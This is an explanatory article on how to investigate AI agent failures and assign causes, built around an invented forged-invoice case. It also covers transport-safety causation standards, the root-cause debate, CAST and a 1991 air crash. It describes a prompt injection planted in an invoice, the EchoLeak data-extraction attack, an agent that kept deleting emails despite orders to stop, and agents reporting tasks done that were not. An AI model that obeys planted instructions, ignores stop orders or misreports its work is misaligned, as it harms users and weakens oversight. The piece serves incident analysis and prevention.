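# Investigating AI failures: the evidence needed to establish a cause

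## What an investigation of an AI failure has to explain

An investigation of an AI failure tries to establish how an AI system came to cause harm or act against its users' wishes. Developers investigate to repair their systems, while insurers, regulators and courts need the findings to decide who is responsible. These investigations have become more necessary as AI agents have spread. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as an email account or a payment system, so it can delete files or pay bills by mistake. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is one indication of how serious AI failures can be.

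The standard definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss. For example, an AI agent paying a forged bill is an incident, but it is a hazard if a clerk stops the payment in time.

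Under the definition, "use" includes misuse and uses the maker never intended, and an indirect link to the harm is enough. Calling an event an AI incident therefore doesn't establish what went wrong, or even whether the AI system malfunctioned.

### An invented example: the forged invoice

Consider an invented case. A company has an agent that handles supplier invoices. Its standing instructions contain a payment rule: before paying into a bank account that is not on the supplier register, get a member of staff to confirm the account. One Thursday an employee types, "Please clear the outstanding invoices by tomorrow." The inbox holds eleven invoices. One of them is a forgery, which carries a regular supplier's name and a fraudster's account number. The agent pays it, 40,000 euros, without asking anyone. Investigators find three suspects:

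- (A) The forged invoice contains a line of text, meant for any software that reads it, stating that the account check can be skipped.
- (B) The harness, which is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results, had trimmed the input to save space. The payment rule was in the part it removed.
- (C) The request was ambiguous. To "clear" invoices can mean to pay them, or to go through them and prepare them for approval.

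Suspect A is a prompt injection, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes as malicious instructions hidden in content an agent has to process. The same post lists the problem behind suspect C among the harder unsolved ones in agent development: an agent that stops at every doubt is of little use, but one that always carries on will sometimes misread what the user wanted. All three conditions were present when the money left the account. Any of them may have been enough alone or may have made no difference, and what it takes to call one of them "the cause" is disputed.

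### The layers in which a fault can lie

Anthropic divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, using the example of an agent that files travel expenses. The model reads the receipts and plans the work. The harness may include an instruction never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. The tools give the agent access to the expense software, without which it could read a receipt but not file it. The environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach, which differ between a company laptop and a private phone. An investigator also has to examine the servers that run the model and the people and rules around the whole system.

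Faults in a trained model come from its training data and methods. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Its example of faulty instructions is a May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which led Grok to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. (A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation.) To users, both failures looked like a chatbot with strange opinions, but the first required a change to the model and the second an edit to the system prompt.

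In the invoice case, the tools and data include a payment tool that accepts any account number and an inbox that anyone can send documents to. The servers usually belong to the model's provider, and conditions on them can change a model's output in ways the customer cannot see. The people include whoever at the company decided that the agent could pay 40,000 euros without a second signature.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes differently, into a chain. System factors, such as training and harness design, and contextual factors, such as the task and the documents the agent reads, lead to cognitive errors. The paper uses this term for failures to notice an input, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice, without implying that the agent has a humanlike mind. Cognitive errors are the link nearest to the harm, so an investigator who finds that "the agent misunderstood the rule" still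 has to explain which system and contextual factors led to the misunderstanding.

### One run, step by step

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt, the text given to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request to call a tool. The harness runs any requested call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each one lengthens the prompt, but every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle at once. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter substitute.

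The stored record of a run is its transcript. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that each step should contain the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action the system takes, and what the environment returns. For the forged invoice, the transcript would look like this.

| Step | What happens | What the transcript should hold |
|---|---|---|
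| 1 | The harness assembles the payment rule, the tool list and the employee's request (suspect C) | The full first input |
| 2 | The model requests a search of the inbox, which returns eleven invoices | The tool call and its result |
| 3 | The model opens and pays the ten genuine invoices | Each call and result, with the reasoning |
| 4 | The harness shortens the input, and the payment rule drops out (suspect B) | The input before and after |
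| 5 | The model opens the forged invoice with its planted line (suspect A) | The invoice's complete text |
| 6 | The model calls the payment tool with the fraudster's account number | The call, the reasoning and the bank's response |
| 7 | The model reports that it has cleared all the invoices | The final message |

Real transcripts often contain less. In Codex, according to Bolin, the harness receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block that only the provider's server can decrypt. Compaction also produces an encrypted item, so the owner of the harness cannot directly read what the model retained of the earlier conversation. The server also adds its own system message to the prompt. An investigator looking at step 4 might therefore have every message that passed between the company and the model and still not know exactly what text was in the model's context when it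 paid.

A transcript is also weak evidence of what happened outside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end of the run. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Similarly, the bank statement is better evidence than the transcript of whether the forged invoice was paid.

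### Four questions that need different evidence

An investigator has to establish what happened, which part failed, why it behaved as it did, and whether a proposed fix would prevent a repeat. Investigators can easily move from one of these questions to the next without noticing that they lack the evidence to answer it.

Public accounts of an AI failure can differ even on what happened, as they do for a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had told the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until told, but it started deleting emails. Goldman (2026), in Fortune, reported the loss of the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*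 describes an attempt to delete.

They also differ on which part failed. In the OECD entry, the agent ignored a safety rule, which would point to the model. Yue's own explanation, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, was that the large inbox had triggered compaction and the instruction was lost in the process. That would put the fault in the harness, as with suspect B, since a model cannot follow a rule that is no longer in its input. This is plausible, but it does not by itself explain why the agent kept going despite several new orders to stop. To establish which part failed, an investigator would need the exact input the model received before the first deletion and after each of those orders.

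Explaining why a part behaved as it did requires evidence about its inner workings, or experiments on it. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public advisories described the attack, but not in enough detail to tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Even the developer may not know why a system failed. OpenAI wrote only that changes in the GPT-4o update that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" when combined.

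A fix needs its own tests, run under the conditions in which the failure arose. Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well, but only the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A successful fix also doesn't identify the cause. If the company in the invoice case required a second signature on every payment to a new account, that would probably stop the next forgery whether the cause was the planted text, the missing rule or the vague request.

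### Why the answers are hard to settle

The same input to an AI model can produce different outputs on different runs, a property called nondeterminism. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the output should repeat exactly, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the outputs of commercial services vary even then. The main reason, according to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the load on the servers changes. The servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order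 in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. This changes the totals very slightly, which can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

In an agent, such small differences grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs by running each of 500 programming tasks ten times under every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five, so on over a third of the tasks, five attempts would give a mixture of success and failure. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the share was still about 27%.

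Removing a suspected cause and rerunning the agent once therefore gives only weak evidence. Suppose the purchasing agent pays the forged invoice in three runs out of ten when nothing is changed. An investigator deletes the planted line and runs the agent once more, and it does not pay. This is weak evidence against the planted line, because the agent would not have paid in seven runs out of ten anyway. The reruns do not need to match the original word for word. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that differences between runs matter if they affect properties relevant to the process, and here the relevant property is whether the agent paid.

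Agents vary more from run to run when a request is ambiguous. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but they agreed less on the values they passed to those tools. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on these values was 0.72 for clear requests and 0.52 for ambiguous ones. Only four of the tasks were ambiguous, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The differences did little damage in these tasks, where they were often matters of phrasing, but in a payment, a different value for the account number could send money to the wrong account.

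The model itself is also harder to inspect than an ordinary program, in which an engineer can find the line that approved a payment. A model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and none of them is the rule about supplier accounts. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) cites Chris Olah, one of the company's founders, as saying that such systems are grown more than they are built. They also tend to fail silently. A conventional program often halts with an error message at the point of failure, but Huo and colleagues note that an agent may make a bad decision whose consequences appear many steps later. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can help investigators find that decision, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

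Meanwhile the system under investigation changes. Developers update models and harnesses and withdraw old models, so an outside investigator may be unable to run the version that failed. Records also expire. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they ordinarily stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask that every incident report give the exact model and system version. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form, which has 29 fields. Seven are mandatory, including how the AI system relates to the incident, but the system version and the steps to reproduce the event are optional. A person can therefore file a complete report that lists an AI system as the "direct cause"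 of a loss without recording which version was running.

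## Decide what counts as a cause and how much proof it needs

Before testing the three suspected causes in the invoice case, investigators have to choose a definition of "cause" and decide how probable a causal claim must be for them to report it as a finding. Philosophers, courts and transport investigators have worked on both questions for decades, and their answers differ partly because they need findings for different purposes.

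### The but-for test and its two failures

Under the but-for test, a condition is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates air, sea and rail accidents. Its paper *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), by staff members Michael Walker and Kym Bills, reports that courts use the but-for test widely, that it works well in most situations, and that safety investigators have largely adopted it too.

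The test is sometimes too broad. Suppose a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves ten minutes late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but calling the lateness a cause would teach no one anything about safety. The ATSB therefore counts only conditions that raise the risk of an accident and have a meaningful connection to the one under investigation.

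The but-for test can also exclude real causes. If two hunters shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal, the victim would still have died had only one of them fired. By the test, neither hunter caused the death. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

The forged invoice may be a case of it. Setting aside the ambiguous request leaves the planted line (suspect A) and the missing payment rule (suspect B). Either fault may have been enough on its own, if the line makes the model skip the check even when it has the rule, and a model without the rule has no reason to check. Or the payment may have needed both, if a model with the rule ignores the line, and a model without the rule still holds off paying an unfamiliar account until something indicates that the account is legitimate.

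| Planted line | Payment rule | Does the agent pay, if either fault is enough? | Does the agent pay, if it takes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Missing | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Missing | Yes | No |
| Present | In the input | Yes | No |
| Absent | In the input | No | No |

The first row shows what happened. If the payment required both faults, removing either one prevents it, so both pass the but-for test. If either fault was enough, removing only one changes nothing, so both fail. An investigator who restores the rule, sees the agent pay again and dismisses suspect B may therefore be overlooking a fault that could have caused the loss by itself. To avoid this, investigators have to remove suspects together as well as one at a time.

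### Two repairs to the test

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that condition. For the invoice, one such set contains the employee's request, the forged invoice, a payment tool that accepts any account number, and the missing rule. If either fault is enough, this set guarantees the payment, but it no longer does when the missing rule is removed from the set. The same is true of a set with the planted line in place of the missing rule, so both faults are causes. The ATSB noted in 2008 that the test does not solve every problem of the but-for test and was not widely used.

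One difficulty is preemption, in which one fault takes effect and prevents a second from having any effect. The planted line stated that the account check could be skipped. If the harness had already removed the rule requiring that check, the model had no check to skip, and the line may have had no effect. The line would still belong to a sufficient set, because it would have overridden the rule if the rule had been present. A simple reading of NESS therefore counts the line as a cause even if it had no effect.

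The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl offered a more exact repair in 2005. They define causes relative to a causal model, which, as Andreas and Guenther (2022) explain, specifies which events occur and how certain events depend on others. The investigator may alter other parts of the model before applying the but-for test, to reveal a dependence that the second fault was hiding. In plain words, a condition is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three requirements:

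- The condition and the outcome both really occurred.
- Under some setting of the other variables, the outcome occurs with the condition and does not occur without it. With the condition in place, the outcome must also still occur when the investigator resets any of the events in between to what they really were.
- The condition contains nothing superfluous.

For the invoice, let L be 1 if the planted line is present, M be 1 if the rule is missing, and P be 1 if the agent pays. If either fault is enough, P = max(L, M). In the actual case, L and M are both 1, and changing L to 0 leaves P at 1. But if the investigator first restores the rule, setting M to 0, then P equals L and the payment depends on the line. The line is therefore an actual cause, and by the same argument, so is the missing rule.

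The verdict changes if the causal model includes another variable, R, which is 1 if the agent relied on the line to set the rule aside and 0 otherwise. R can be 1 only when both the line and the rule are in the input, so R = L × (1 − M), and the agent pays if the rule is missing or if R is 1. In the actual run the rule was missing, so R was 0. If we restore the rule, keep the line, and reset R to 0, its value in the actual run, the agent does not pay. The line now fails the second requirement, while the missing rule still passes.

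These two models predict the same payments in all four rows of the table, so an investigator can't determine which is right through reruns that only add or remove the line and the rule. The investigator needs evidence of what the AI relied on when it acted, such as its reasoning trace or its internal workings. The philosophical debate also continues. Guenther describes overdetermination and preemption as problems that still challenge counterfactual accounts of causation.

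### Building a causal graph

An accident usually has more than two candidate causes, and many of them act through others. Why-Because Analysis, a method from Peter Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld University, therefore applies the but-for test to one link at a time. It produces a graph in which each node is a causal factor and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect.

The analyst applies two tests. In the Counterfactual Test, as Sanders words it in *Why-Because Analysis*, the analyst asks whether the effect could have occurred if the factor had not. If not, the factor is a necessary causal factor, and the analyst links it to the effect with an arrow. In the Causal Sufficiency Test, the analyst asks whether the effect necessarily occurs when all the listed causes are present. If not, the analyst has left something out. When every small part of a graph passes both tests, the whole graph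 passes, so analysts can divide a complex accident into manageable pieces.

Sanders illustrates the method with a collision between two Australian trains. The 14 factors in the graph include a second train entering an occupied stretch of track, the signaller's belief that this stretch was clear, a telephone failure, and the lack of a board showing where trains were. A report that stopped at the driver's failure to brake would have left out most of these factors.

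A first attempt at the invoice case might contain these links:

| Effect | Candidate cause | Could the effect have occurred without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses 40,000 euros | The agent pays the forged invoice | No |
| The agent pays the forged invoice | The payment tool accepts accounts that are not on the register | No |
| The agent pays the forged invoice | The payment rule is missing from the input | Yes, since a model can break a rule it has |
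| The payment rule is missing from the input | The harness shortens the input | No |
| The payment rule is missing from the input | The rule stands in a part that the harness may remove | No |

The third row is a problem when the method is applied to AI agents. A language model can disobey an instruction in its context, so the answer to "could it have happened anyway?" is almost always yes. Applied strictly, the Counterfactual Test would remove nearly every arrow that passes through a model's choice. The Causal Sufficiency Test has the same weakness, because no list of conditions makes a payment certain if the agent pays in only three runs out of ten.

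Overdetermination also affects the method. RVS, the Bielefeld group, traces the Counterfactual Test to the philosopher David Lewis's work of 1973. Andreas and Guenther point out that when two causes are each sufficient, Lewis's original account identifies neither, so RVS is too generous when it writes that the test has withstood detailed criticism since then. The sufficiency test gives some protection. If an analyst strikes out both the planted line and the missing rule, the remaining factors do not explain why the agent failed to ask for confirmation, which leaves a visible gap in the graph.

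The graph is still useful if investigators replace "could" with a statement of probability, because it makes them trace suspect B back to the harness and to whoever put the payment rule where the harness could delete it.

### How probable "probably" is

The ATSB builds probability into its definition. A contributing safety factor is an event or condition that increases risk and without which at least one of the following would be true:

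- the accident or incident would probably not have occurred;
- its harmful consequences would probably not have occurred or been as serious;
- another contributing safety factor would probably not have occurred or existed.

"Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66%. The bureau took this figure in 2007 from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had defined such words for its own reports. The bureau's earlier guidelines set the threshold at 75%, but it considered the difference minimal because people can only estimate these probabilities roughly. It reasoned that a much higher standard would leave investigators with little to report beyond the last actions and technical faults before a crash, and that a lower one would produce factors many readers would consider weak.

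For AI agents, the requirement that a factor increases risk matters as much as the threshold. Suppose again that an unchanged agent pays the forged invoice in three runs out of ten. An investigator deletes the supplier's logo from the invoice, and the agent still pays in three runs out of ten. It declines in the other 70%, which is above the threshold, so the logo would be a contributing factor under the counterfactual clause alone. The definition excludes the logo only because the logo does not raise the rate of payment. Investigators therefore need the failure rate both with and without the suspected factor.

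#### Existence, influence and importance

ATSB investigators put each potential factor through up to three tests. The test for existence establishes whether the event happened or the condition was present. Direct observations and recordings are the best evidence, but investigators also consider whether any evidence they would expect the factor to leave is missing. The ATSB warns against circular arguments. In the invoice case, it would be circular to infer from the payment alone that the rule was missing and then use the missing rule to explain the payment.

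Factors that pass go on to the test for influence, which establishes whether the factor affected the accident or another contributing factor. The bureau's guidelines list 13 criteria, of which several carry over directly to the invoice case:

- **Timing:** Did the harness remove the rule before the model called the payment tool?
- **Location:** Did the planted line reach the model, or did it sit in a part of the file that the harness never extracted?
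- **Reversibility:** Do the payments stop when investigators take the factor away?
- **Assumptions:** What else has to be true for the explanation to work?
- **Alternatives:** Would another fault explain the same evidence equally well?

The ambiguous request, suspect C, shows why the order of the tests is useful. The ambiguity existed, because "clear" could mean either "pay" or "prepare for approval". Whether it had any influence depends on what the employee meant, which an interview could settle. If the employee wanted the invoices paid, the agent read the request correctly and the ambiguity made no difference. If the employee wanted them prepared for approval, the agent had already misread the request when it paid the ten genuine invoices, before the harness removed anything.

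Investigators apply the test for importance to a factor that existed but had no demonstrable influence. They consider how often it has occurred before, how many operations it could affect, and whether anything is in place to catch it. Even if the employee did mean "pay", a company that gives such requests to agents every day has reason to change the wording. The ATSB stresses that a condition that played no part in one accident may be more dangerous in future than one that did.

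For each finding, investigators must fill in a table that lists all relevant evidence for and against the claim, with the strengths and weaknesses of each item. If they don't have enough evidence to estimate how likely the claim is, they write that they could not determine it, because calling it "unlikely" would wrongly suggest that they had reason to doubt it.

#### Links and whole chains

Under the third clause of the definition, a factor can qualify by affecting another factor, even if it isn't directly connected to the accident. The ATSB calls this a link-by-link approach. The alternative is a relative-to-occurrence approach, in which each factor must be connected to the accident itself.

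The difference grows with each link in the causal chain. Suppose a tired first mate makes a mistake, the ship runs aground, and a shift roster contributed to the fatigue. If the roster probably caused the fatigue (67%) and the fatigue probably caused the mistake (67%), the probability that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%. With 90% for each link, it would be 81%. The roster can therefore be a contributing factor even if the mate would more likely than not have made the same mistake with a better roster. In the invoice case, investigators might find that poor testing of the harness contributed to the loss of the rule, and that the loss of the rule contributed to the payment, but they could not conclude from this that better testing would probably have saved the money.

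Investigators who assess each causal link separately disagree about how probable a link must be. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins accepts any link that is more likely than not, so a chain of two links could have a probability of just over 25%. Ladkin has required near certainty for each link, which according to the ATSB limited how many organisational factors the analysis could identify.

The bureau's approach drew objections after its investigation of a 2005 air crash near Lockhart River in Queensland. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority, the regulator whose oversight the report had criticised, argued that 66% was too low a threshold. The Queensland coroner doubted that anyone could gauge human behaviour so precisely. The bureau replied that the figure was only a guide to the meaning of "probable", and that any other standard would involve the same difficulty. AeroSafety World (2008) reported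 that two independent assessments, by the head of a government review and a state coroner, found most of the criticism unwarranted.

CASA had a stronger point about communication. Its chief executive publicly denied that the regulator had caused the pilots' errors, although the report had connected the two only through a chain of intermediate factors. CASA later told the bureau that such a chain was too complex to summarize in a press release. An AI developer that publishes a link-by-link finding should expect the same misreading, and should state next to each factor which other factor it contributed to.

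### Why a safety finding is not a finding of liability

Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. In the edition that the ATSB quotes, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. Investigators must determine causes where possible, but the edition sets no numerical standard of proof. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which issues the annex, advises investigators to state a cause definitely when they are certain of it and to use a word such as "probable" when they are reasonably sure.

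The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports a "probable cause", which its manual defines as the conditions or events that most probably caused the accident. A 2000 study by the research organisation RAND, cited by the ATSB, found that in practice the board and the parties to the investigation demanded more certainty when an accident received more public attention. At times they treated "probable" as close to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

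| Inquiry | Purpose | What investigators or judges must connect | How probable it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATSB investigation | Prevention | Each factor to the next | More than 66% for each link |
| NTSB investigation | Prevention | The cause to the accident | "Most probably", with no fixed figure |
| Australian coroner's inquest | Cause of death and prevention | The cause to the death | More than 50% |
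| Civil court | Responsibility for damage | The conduct to the damage | More than 50% |
| Criminal court | Guilt | The accused to the crime | Beyond reasonable doubt |

Criminal courts give no official probability for proof beyond reasonable doubt. American research that the ATSB summarises found that people generally put it at 90% or higher. They put "clear and convincing evidence", an intermediate standard in some US civil cases, at about 66%.

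A court does not accept a probability alone as proof of a cause. If 51% of failures in a type of engine came from one manufacturing defect, this would not prove that the defect caused the next failure, because nothing connects the defect to that particular engine. Similarly, a statistic showing that most fraudulent payments by agents involve prompt injection would not prove that the planted line caused this one. Australian civil courts also expect stronger evidence for more serious allegations, although the threshold formally stays at 50%. This is the Briginshaw principle, named after a 1938 case. The ATSB applies something similar only in extreme cases such as sabotage. It argues that wider use would make findings about people and organisations harder to reach than findings about machines, and would distort comparisons between accidents.

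A remote factor proved to 66% may still fall short of the civil standard of 50%, because the 66% applies to one link in the causal chain and the court needs a connection to the damage. Wright divides a negligence claim into three inquiries, of which only the second concerns causation: whether the defendant behaved wrongly, whether that wrongful conduct contributed to the injury, and whether some legal principle relieves the defendant of liability anyway. Proof that the company let its agent pay 40,000 euros without a second signature would not settle whether a reasonable company would have done the same.

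The two kinds of inquiry also gather evidence differently. ATSB investigators interview people in confidence and can require them to answer even if the answers incriminate them. In return, Australian law bars the bureau's reports from civil and criminal proceedings. Without such protection, witnesses and companies have reason to withhold what investigators need. Walker argued in the ISASI Forum (2009), a magazine for air safety investigators, that courts and safety investigations should approach causation differently because their purposes differ. The separation is never complete, however. People on all sides of American air-crash litigation describe the NTSB's findings as the "roadmap to liability", according to the RAND study.

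### The dispute over root cause

Each cause in a graph has causes of its own, so investigators have to stop somewhere. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, defines a root cause as a necessary causal factor with no causal predecessor under the stopping rule. The stopping rule is the analyst's reasoned and explicit way of deciding when to stop, so the same accident has a different root cause under a different rule.

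Investigators using the same causal graph can name at least three different causes in the forged invoice case, depending on where they stop. One who stops at the last deliberate wrongdoing will name the line the fraudster planted. One who stops at the first thing a programmer can repair will name the harness. One who continues to managers' decisions will name the policy that let an agent make large payments alone.

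Several safety researchers reject the concept of a root cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in medicine, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that serious accidents need several faults, none sufficient alone, so they have no isolated cause. Erik Hollnagel, James Reason and Jean Pariès made a similar case about complex systems in 2006. If every fault was necessary, the but-for test cannot single one out as the root. Sidney Dekker prefers to speak of explanations because he thinks investigators construct a cause by choosing where to look. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that investigators often stop when they find something familiar or something they know how to fix, or when they run out of information.

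Defenders of the term care more about repair than about completeness. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines root cause analysis as identifying the cause of a failure "so it can be removed". That is a sensible aim for a production line on which a fifth of the items fail inspection, because engineers can find what spoils the items, change it and count the failures again. The US Department of Energy similarly defined root causes as conditions whose correction would prevent a recurrence. Naming a cause also makes it possible to assign someone to fix it, whereas a list of 25 factors may lead everyone to put off acting. Ladkin objects that nobody can remove something that has already happened, and that some investigations are meant to assign responsibility, not to repair anything.

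The history of the ATSB mostly supports the critics. Its predecessor named a single cause for each accident until 1983, when a tribunal criticised it for listing only a pilot's action. It then began to report "significant factors", but investigators read the term so strictly that organisational problems rarely qualified, and many accounts remained shallow. However, the ATSB also found that some organisations take a safety problem seriously only when an investigation shows that it contributed to an accident. This supports the defenders' belief that naming a cause leads to action, but it doesn't justify naming only one.

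Ezell and colleagues note that a 2025 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI required a root cause analysis after serious incidents without saying how to do one. Two developers could meet that requirement using different rules for when to stop tracing causes, and nobody could compare their reports. An investigator who uses the term "root cause" should therefore publish the stopping rule and the factors that lie beyond it.

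### CAST, the systems alternative

Leveson's own method is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. It is based on an accident model in which losses result from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, which can happen even when every component works as designed. In the invoice case, for example, the harness may have shortened the input exactly as its programmers intended. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an analysis into five parts.

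1. **Assemble the basic information.** Investigators set the boundaries of the system and identify the loss and the hazard, meaning the dangerous state that led to it. Here the hazard is that the agent can pay an account nobody has confirmed. From this they derive a constraint the system should have enforced: no money goes to an unregistered account without confirmation. They also set out the events without assigning blame, and list the questions that each event raises.
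2. **Model the control structure.** They draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives. Managers decide what the agent may do, finance staff give it tasks, the harness supplies its instructions, and the model operates the payment tool. The staff's main feedback is the agent's own message that it has cleared the invoices.
3. **Examine each component.** Starting from the bottom, investigators establish what each controller was responsible for, how it contributed to the loss, and why its actions seemed right at the time. The designer of the payment tool may have left out a register check in the belief that the agent would do the checking. The person who wrote the payment rule may not have known that the harness could remove it.
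4. **Look for flaws in the whole structure.** These include poor communication, weak safety management and changes over time. Perhaps the company first used the agent for small invoices, then raised the limit without testing it on a full inbox.
5. **Recommend improvements.** Investigators propose changes to the control structure, and the organisation assigns people to carry them out and check that they work.

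No step requires investigators to choose a root cause, and the third step makes it hard for them to stop at the explanation "the agent ignored the rule". The method is demanding because investigators need access to designers and managers as well as transcripts. CAST also sets no threshold of proof. A claim about what the tool's designer believed needs evidence like any other, so investigators can sensibly combine CAST with a standard such as the ATSB's.

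### Three kinds of factor for AI agents

CAST was made for organisations and machines in general, so an investigator who reaches the AI model in the third step needs more specific possible causes to check. Ezell and colleagues provide these by dividing their system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors into narrower categories. They drew on human factors research, which traces accidents from organisational practices to individual mistakes. Their term "scaffolding" largely refers to the harness.

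| Kind of factor | Subdivisions | Candidates in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The harness removes the payment rule (B) |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, information | The request is ambiguous (C), the tool accepts any account, the invoice contains a planted line (A) |
| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | The model overlooks the rule, misreads the request, or gives the line priority over the rule |

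The four cognitive functions occur in sequence. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant adding card payments to a web application. The assistant might overlook existing code (observation) or fail to recognize that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or write the code without proper error handling (action execution).

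Investigators can use these categories to form hypotheses, which they then have to test, and to rule hypotheses out. If the payment rule was missing from the input, the model cannot have overlooked it. An investigator who has recorded "failure of observation" should withdraw that finding after learning that the harness removed the rule. If the rule was present, investigators still don't know, as with EchoLeak, whether the model mistook the planted line for a legitimate instruction or followed it knowing it wasn't one. A developer would probably need different training to correct each error.

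Ezell and colleagues separate system from context partly because different people can change each. A developer can make the harness filter incoming documents, while a company can restrict which documents reach the agent. The boundary is sometimes unclear. For example, a reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever category helps them find a useful correction. They acknowledge that their lists are incomplete, and that their cognitive categories are coarse because researchers understand little about how agents process a task.

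Ezell and colleagues' taxonomy has a larger gap in how it covers the organisation that uses the agent. It has no levels for organisational influences or unsafe supervision, though the aviation scheme they cite as a model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has both. An investigator could fill in all three of the taxonomy's categories for the forged invoice without asking who allowed the agent to pay 40,000 euros on its own. Investigators doing a CAST analysis would reach that question in the second step, when they add the managers to the control structure.

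## Learn from transport accidents where the recording was incomplete

People investigating AI failures often have too little evidence to establish a cause. Transport investigators have faced the same problem for decades, and they explain in their published reports which missing recordings prevented which conclusions. The fullest example is a series of three losses of control in Boeing 737s. US investigators took ten years to reach a finding on the first.

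An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements, known as parameters, such as altitude and airspeed. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds.

### United 585: five parameters and no cause

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was about to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right, pitched nose down and hit the ground, killing all 25 people aboard. The plane went out of control about nine seconds before impact.

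The data recorder stored altitude, airspeed, compass heading and radio use once a second, and vertical acceleration eight times a second. It did not record how far the aircraft was banked or anything about the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right.

Investigators therefore had to calculate the bank angle. In a steady, balanced turn, the rate of turn equals g × tan(bank angle) ÷ speed. At 155 knots, a heading that changes by 2.6 degrees a second implies a bank of about 20 degrees. But the formula is least reliable when the rudder is deflected, which is the situation the investigators most needed to examine. The aircraft then slides sideways through the air, and its nose can swing faster than the bank alone would turn it.

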